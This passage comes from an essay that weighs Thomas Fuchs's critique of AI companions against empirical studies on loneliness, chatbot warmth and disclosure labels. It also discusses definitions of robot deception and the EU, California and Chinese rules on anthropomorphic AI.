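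SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia experiment in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues divided nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, one chatted daily with an AI companion that the researchers had made as supportive as possible, and one wrote a single sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the AI companion did no better than the journal.

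This is good evidence for Fuchs, because it suggests that people lose something if they choose an AI companion over a stranger. It also narrows his argument, because the students who benefited were only typing and didn't need to see each other's faces or share a room. Having a person at the other end may be what counts. But students might also later meet a fellow student for lunch, which they can't do with an AI companion, so the experiment doesn't isolate the feeling of being understood.

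The most direct test of displacement is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, half for fourteen days and half for one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and helped the researchers detect cheating. Over the two weeks, the fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, reported more social support and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again.

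The effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) during the two weeks. Mood and general well-being did not change. Total time spent socializing was not significantly higher over the whole period, though the gap between the groups grew from day to day. In the fourteen-day group, 86% completed the final survey of the period, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for this difference in dropout, but such adjustments rest on assumptions about the people who left. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have made a point of seeing friends because the study was about life without AI.

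Even with these reservations, it is the best evidence that AI use can displace human contact. But the displacement differed from the kind Fuchs describes, because ChatGPT 
saved participants the trouble of asking other people rather than being taken for a friend. Most participants used it mainly for productivity, a fifth had never used it socially, and relationships or personal reflection made up only about 3% of conversation topics. When they lost access, some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues.

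This trial shows that human contact can shrink without any self-deception. When that happens, clearing up the confusion about whether machines have feelings would not bring the contact back. Fuchs could welcome the result and say that simulated friendship would displace even more human contact, which may be true but which this trial cannot show.

### Young people with AI friends

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must have had one too.

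Few young people seem enthralled by their AI companions. In most countries, they were more likely to rate the companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, but only 12% of the Poles did. Such a large difference would be surprising if lifelike machines by themselves made people forget that nobody is there, since much the same chatbots are available in both countries. But people may judge a chatbot by lower standards than they would a friend, and Gallup's researchers warn against comparing the ratings directly.

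Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Fuchs would say that the AI friend takes the place of people. But loneliness may instead lead people to seek company from AI. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and some of them probably open a chatbot for the same reason. Something else, such as unhappiness at home, could also make a teenager both lonely and fond of a chatbot. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), a local news report on an international study, says that young people's well-being was more closely linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. The survey questioned people at only one point in time, so it cannot show which came first, and Gault quotes the researchers saying that it cannot establish whether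 AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships.

According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford found that the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. This fits Fuchs's account. Confiding in a person usually brings the two closer, partly because the other person confides something in return, and a chatbot has nothing of its own to confide. But people in trouble also have more to confide, so the low well-being may have come first. As Zhao and colleagues point out, observational studies cannot separate the effects of AI from existing differences between people.

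### Feeling better and being understood

The studies agree most about whether people form bonds with these programs. Company researchers, university researchers and pollsters all find people who describe a relationship with one, often within days and knowing full well that it is a program. The findings are mixed on whether the programs displace human contact. Heavy users of chatbots tend to be worse off, but changing the voice or the topic made no significant difference, and the clearest loss of human contact occurred among people who mostly wanted help with tasks.

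The studies' results seem to conflict most on whether chatbots help. Therabot's users improved, while students with an AI companion did no better than students who kept a journal. But Therabot drew on established therapies for people with clinical symptoms, while the companion only offered lonely students friendly company. Both results can be true, because a program can teach someone to question a gloomy thought without being much of a friend.

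Fuchs can accept this, since he never denied that a program might relieve symptoms. A patient's depression can lift without anyone understanding the patient, just as sleeping pills can work without anyone understanding the person who takes them. The transference argument also still holds, because a fall in symptom scores over four weeks doesn't measure whether a patient has stopped expecting rejection from everybody.

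When Fuchs writes that machines "cheat people out of real communication", he assumes that real communication was available. In the Therabot trial, the people who did not get the chatbot went on a waiting list. Those who did get it used it instead of waiting, and would have been worse off without it. Patients could still lose human contact if a health service later used the chatbot to justify employing fewer therapists. To find out whether that happens, researchers would have to count therapists and appointments before and after chatbots are introduced, as well as measure patients' symptoms.

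## What Fuchs recommends for the design and presentation of artificial agents

At the end of *Understanding Sophia?*, Fuchs asks for changes in what chatbots and social robots tell their users, how people talk about these systems, and how much a society values meeting in person. He does not call for a ban on the systems themselves.

### What he asks for, and why

Fuchs argues that AI systems should identify themselves as artificial and must not deceive people who deal with them in good faith. Otherwise, he says, they create a "pseudo-community" that deprives people of real interaction. He notes that a friendly online partner or an empathetic online therapist may already be a chatbot. Most people can no longer recognise a chatbot from a few minutes of typed conversation, so they depend on being told that they are talking to one.

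The systems should also avoid emotional language such as "I care", "I like you" or "I'm sad". Fuchs recommends this generally, but he insists on it most for child rearing and the care of older people, where users may not yet, or may no longer, be able to tell the original from the simulation. A notice that the voice belongs to a machine does little for such users. A resident with dementia may forget it within minutes, so the system's wording matters more.

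Fuchs also recommends that people describe these systems more carefully, using terms such as "simulated intentionality", "seemingly expressive behavior" and "simulated social interactions", because careless words blur the difference between the living and the artificial. He follows his own advice when he writes that Woebot gives "seemingly understanding" responses. But he also calls Sophia "she", remarks that the word is typically reserved for people, and accepts the anthropomorphism for the moment. One drawback of his terms is that "simulated" already implies that the system is not conscious, which his argument from living bodies does not prove. A journalist might do better to write that the chatbot "produced" a sentence, which is accurate whether or not the chatbot is conscious.

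Finally, Fuchs wants a new awareness of what embodied relationships mean to people, and a society that values and nurtures them. He covers this in one short passage of the paper and says more in his Bremen slides. Infants need others to touch, hold and carry them, and those who go without can develop serious disorders. Adults can see each other on a screen from anywhere, but they have to be together to touch. Fuchs calls for "a new culture" of the body and the senses, but doesn't say who should pay for it or what a school or a care home should do differently. Still, this is the only one of his demands that addresses the loss of contact Zhao and colleagues measured, because a less affectionate ChatGPT would have been just as useful for practical tasks.

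### When a robot deceives someone

Fuchs takes his definition of deception from Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*. On this definition, deception occurs when a robot's appearance and programmed behaviour create an illusion, for example that it has feelings, or that it "understands you or loves you". Because the definition depends on the effect on the user, the illusion counts as deception even if the manufacturer meant no harm and printed a notice on the box.

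Some robot ethicists think deception requires an intention to create a false belief. On this view, PARO, the robotic seal, deceives nobody when it comforts residents, as long as no one tries to pass it off as a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that both animals and people can form false beliefs without anyone intending it. That seems right, since birds avoid hoverflies that look like wasps, even though the hoverflies don't intend to mislead them.

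Sharkey and Sharkey also hold that deception in social robotics is wrong *when* it harms individuals or society. Fuchs goes from their definition to a general requirement that leaves out this condition. The harm he has in mind is the loss of real communication, but a resident who mistakes PARO for a live animal does not necessarily suffer that loss.

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher classifies robots' false signals differently from Fuchs. A robot can give a false signal about the world outside it, about a feeling or ability it only appears to have, or about an ability it has but conceals. Danaher doubts that merely apparent feelings are best described as deception, and uses "betrayal" only for concealed abilities. A doll that secretly records a child would be a case of betrayal, but one that says "I'm sad" would not. Fuchs's rules cover apparent feelings but largely omit concealed abilities.

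### Rewriting a chatbot's condolences

The Bremen slides show a chatbot's side of a conversation with a bereaved user called Jessica. The rewritten versions in the right-hand column illustrate how Fuchs's rules might apply, but he did not write them.

| Line on the slide | Possible version under Fuchs's rules |
|---|---|
| "I am really proud of you." | "Many people find it hard to talk about a death. You have just done it." |
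| "Gosh that's really tough, Jessica!" | "Losing someone close is painful for most people, Jessica." |
| "You can be completely open and honest here." | "This is a program. No person is reading as you type, but the company stores the conversation." |

People are proud of someone whose life matters to them, so the original line about pride implies that Jessica's life matters to the program. The new version keeps her achievement but removes that implication. This is a loss for her, because most grieving people would rather hear that somebody is proud of them than that they have managed a difficult task. The new line is also still praise, and it is unclear who is giving it.

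"Gosh that's really tough" contains neither the word "I" nor the name of a feeling, so a filter for phrases like "I'm sad" would let it through. But people say "gosh" when something has struck them, so by Sharkey and Sharkey's standard the sentence can mislead as much as "I'm sad" does. Fuchs therefore needs a rule about the impression a sentence makes, which is much harder to write and enforce than a list of phrases. Even using her name is a doubtful case, because a name sounds intimate in a conversation about a death, though it doesn't suggest fondness in a letter from a bank.

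The invitation to be open and honest is true in one sense, because the program cannot be shocked. But it also sounds like a promise of confidentiality, which only the company can keep. The new version is less inviting, so Jessica may write less. That would be a loss if writing helps her, but it would protect her if she was about to reveal something she would not want a company to have.

Another line on the slide tells Jessica that it is quite normal to feel down and confused when talking about the loss. This line could stay, because it is about people and makes no claim about the program. So a chatbot that followed Fuchs's recommendations could still offer some comfort, and Jessica might still hear kindness in it.

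### Whether it is enough to tell people

Fuchs's own evidence suggests that disclosure isn't enough, since Woebot's users formed bonds with it although they knew it was a program. A stricter test is to give people the same conversation and change only the label. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes in full an experiment of this kind by the psychologist Markus Heinrichs and his colleagues at Freiburg and Heidelberg.

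University students aged 18 to 35 exchanged typed answers to personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, with an unseen partner. Psychologists designed the procedure to make strangers feel close quickly. The partner's answers were written in advance, some by six real students and the others by PaLM 2, a Google language model that answered as six invented students. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

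The 334 participants in this comparison gave an average rating of 4.17 when they believed the partner was human and 3.72 when they believed it was an AI. During the conversation, closeness rose by 1.21 points with the human label and 1.03 with the AI label, so the increase was about 85% as large when the partner was labelled an AI. Participants who thought they were writing to an AI wrote a little less, averaging 182 words instead of 198, but used about the same proportion of words about themselves, their feelings and other people.

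Fuchs is right, then, that people who know they are talking to an AI can still become attached to it. But the circles measure closeness, and nobody asked these students whether they thought the AI had feelings. Bohn, in *The Illusion of Sentience*, compares the impression of a feeling partner to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. She concludes that transparency rules are not enough. The comparison is more reassuring than she suggests, because a carpenter who has measured the lines will still cut the wood to the right length. In Fuchs's terms, the carpenter has kept the as-if consciousness. An experiment with one fifteen-minute exchange is too short to show whether chatbot users keep it over a year of daily conversation.

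The same experiment offers some support for Fuchs's rule about wording. Among participants who discussed personal topics and believed their partner was human, those who read the AI's answers felt closer to their partner (4.48) than those who read the real students' answers (3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who used more such words. In a similar experiment, reported in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) found that people's reactions depended on how good and how humanlike the responses seemed.

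So emotional self-description probably helps create the bond. PaLM 2's answers included made-up treasured memories, the kind of language Fuchs objects to. But Kleinert and colleagues had only twelve sets of answers to personal questions, which may have differed in other ways, and did not compare a warm and a neutral version of the same AI.

Bohn proposes something between a single notice and a ban on warmth. Bertolt Brecht interrupted his plays to remind audiences that they were watching a play, and Bohn is studying how humanlike AI could do something similar. She would also avoid synthetic voices that laugh, sigh or yawn. Fuchs's account of self-deception supports the interruptions, since he thinks people lose the "as if" gradually, and a notice on the first day cannot prevent that.

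### What the law requires

The European Union requires disclosure but does not specifically restrict emotional design. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, providers must design systems such as chatbots, AI agents and avatars so that people who interact with them directly are told they are dealing with AI. No notice is needed where this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person, and otherwise a notice at the first interaction is enough. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it. This could apply to those that use Pepper, a robot Fuchs mentions, which analyses faces and voices to estimate how someone feels. A chatbot may still tell Jessica that it is proud of her, unless this amounts to the kind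 of manipulation the Act prohibits elsewhere. Bohn criticises the Act for not explicitly addressing emotional dependency.

California also requires disclosure but does not forbid a chatbot to use warm language or profess affection. Its companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must give clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If they know a user is a minor, they must always tell the user that the chatbot is artificial and, during long conversations, repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. The law also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users and measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors.

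China also requires disclosure and restricts emotional design. Its Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services came into force on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). A law firm has published the full text in Japanese (Cyberspace Administration of China, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional exchange with the user. Customer service and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve such an exchange.

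Providers in China must tell users that they are dealing with AI, repeat this prominently if a user shows signs of excessive dependence, and remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must not flatter users so much that they induce emotional dependence and damage real relationships, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners.

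Much of this resembles what Fuchs recommends, but the measures also encourage companies to expand into childcare and companionship for older people, where he most wants restraint. They require guidance and prominent warnings for older users, but not plainer language. If a user becomes extremely upset, the provider must promptly generate content that calms them and encourages them to seek help. China restricts the purpose and effects of emotional design but leaves the vocabulary to the provider. The standard is vague, since somebody has to decide when flattery becomes excessive. The same article bans content that goes against "core socialist values", so protecting users is only one of its aims.

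### What a ban on warm language would cost

Such a ban might do the most harm to people with few social contacts. Bastian Schiller, who worked on the labelling experiment, says in a University of Freiburg announcement that chatbots could give them positive experiences resembling a relationship, though he also warns of misuse. In Rehm's interview *KI nimmt auf Skepsis keine Rücksicht* (2026), Heinrichs notes that patients in Germany wait four to seven months for a place in therapy. He would not leave someone with psychosis or a risk of suicide to a chatbot, but he can imagine purpose-built programs for treating a fear of spiders or dogs. He would rather define red lines than demonise or ban the technology.

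Warmth may also help such programs work. When the partner in the Freiburg experiment revealed more, participants tended to reveal slightly more themselves. Someone too ashamed to tell a doctor about their drinking might tell a chatbot that sounded kind. Adults who know they are talking to a program, as Julie did, could reasonably resent a regulator who removed its warmth for their own good. A ban could also easily become silly if it covered messages that deceive nobody, such as a ticket machine's "Sorry, out of order".

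Fuchs could reply that the ticket machine's apology comes from a railway company, which employs people who can be sorry. Similarly, a friend who sends a sympathy card means the verse inside, even if a stranger wrote it. But when a chatbot generates "I am really proud of you", nobody means it. On this view, a program could pass on warmth that a person feels. A hospital's chatbot might tell a patient that a nurse will read the answers on Monday and wants to know how the patient slept, provided this is true. The hospital would then still need the nurse, as Fuchs wants.

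He could add that his rule forbids claims about the program's feelings but still allows gentle wording, as the rewritten lines show. Researchers could test whether such wording is comforting enough to keep people using a helpful program. They could give patients two versions of the same therapy program, one worded as if it had feelings and one not, and compare symptoms, dropout and what the patients believe about the program.

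The choice is hardest in dementia care. Fuchs's rule is best justified there, because a resident may be unable to discount what a robot says. But she may also have the most to gain from a kind voice when she wakes at night and asks for her late husband. Fuchs would want a carer to go to her. If too few carers are on duty, she would hear only a neutral robot voice under his rule, and that may frighten her more than a falsely kind one.
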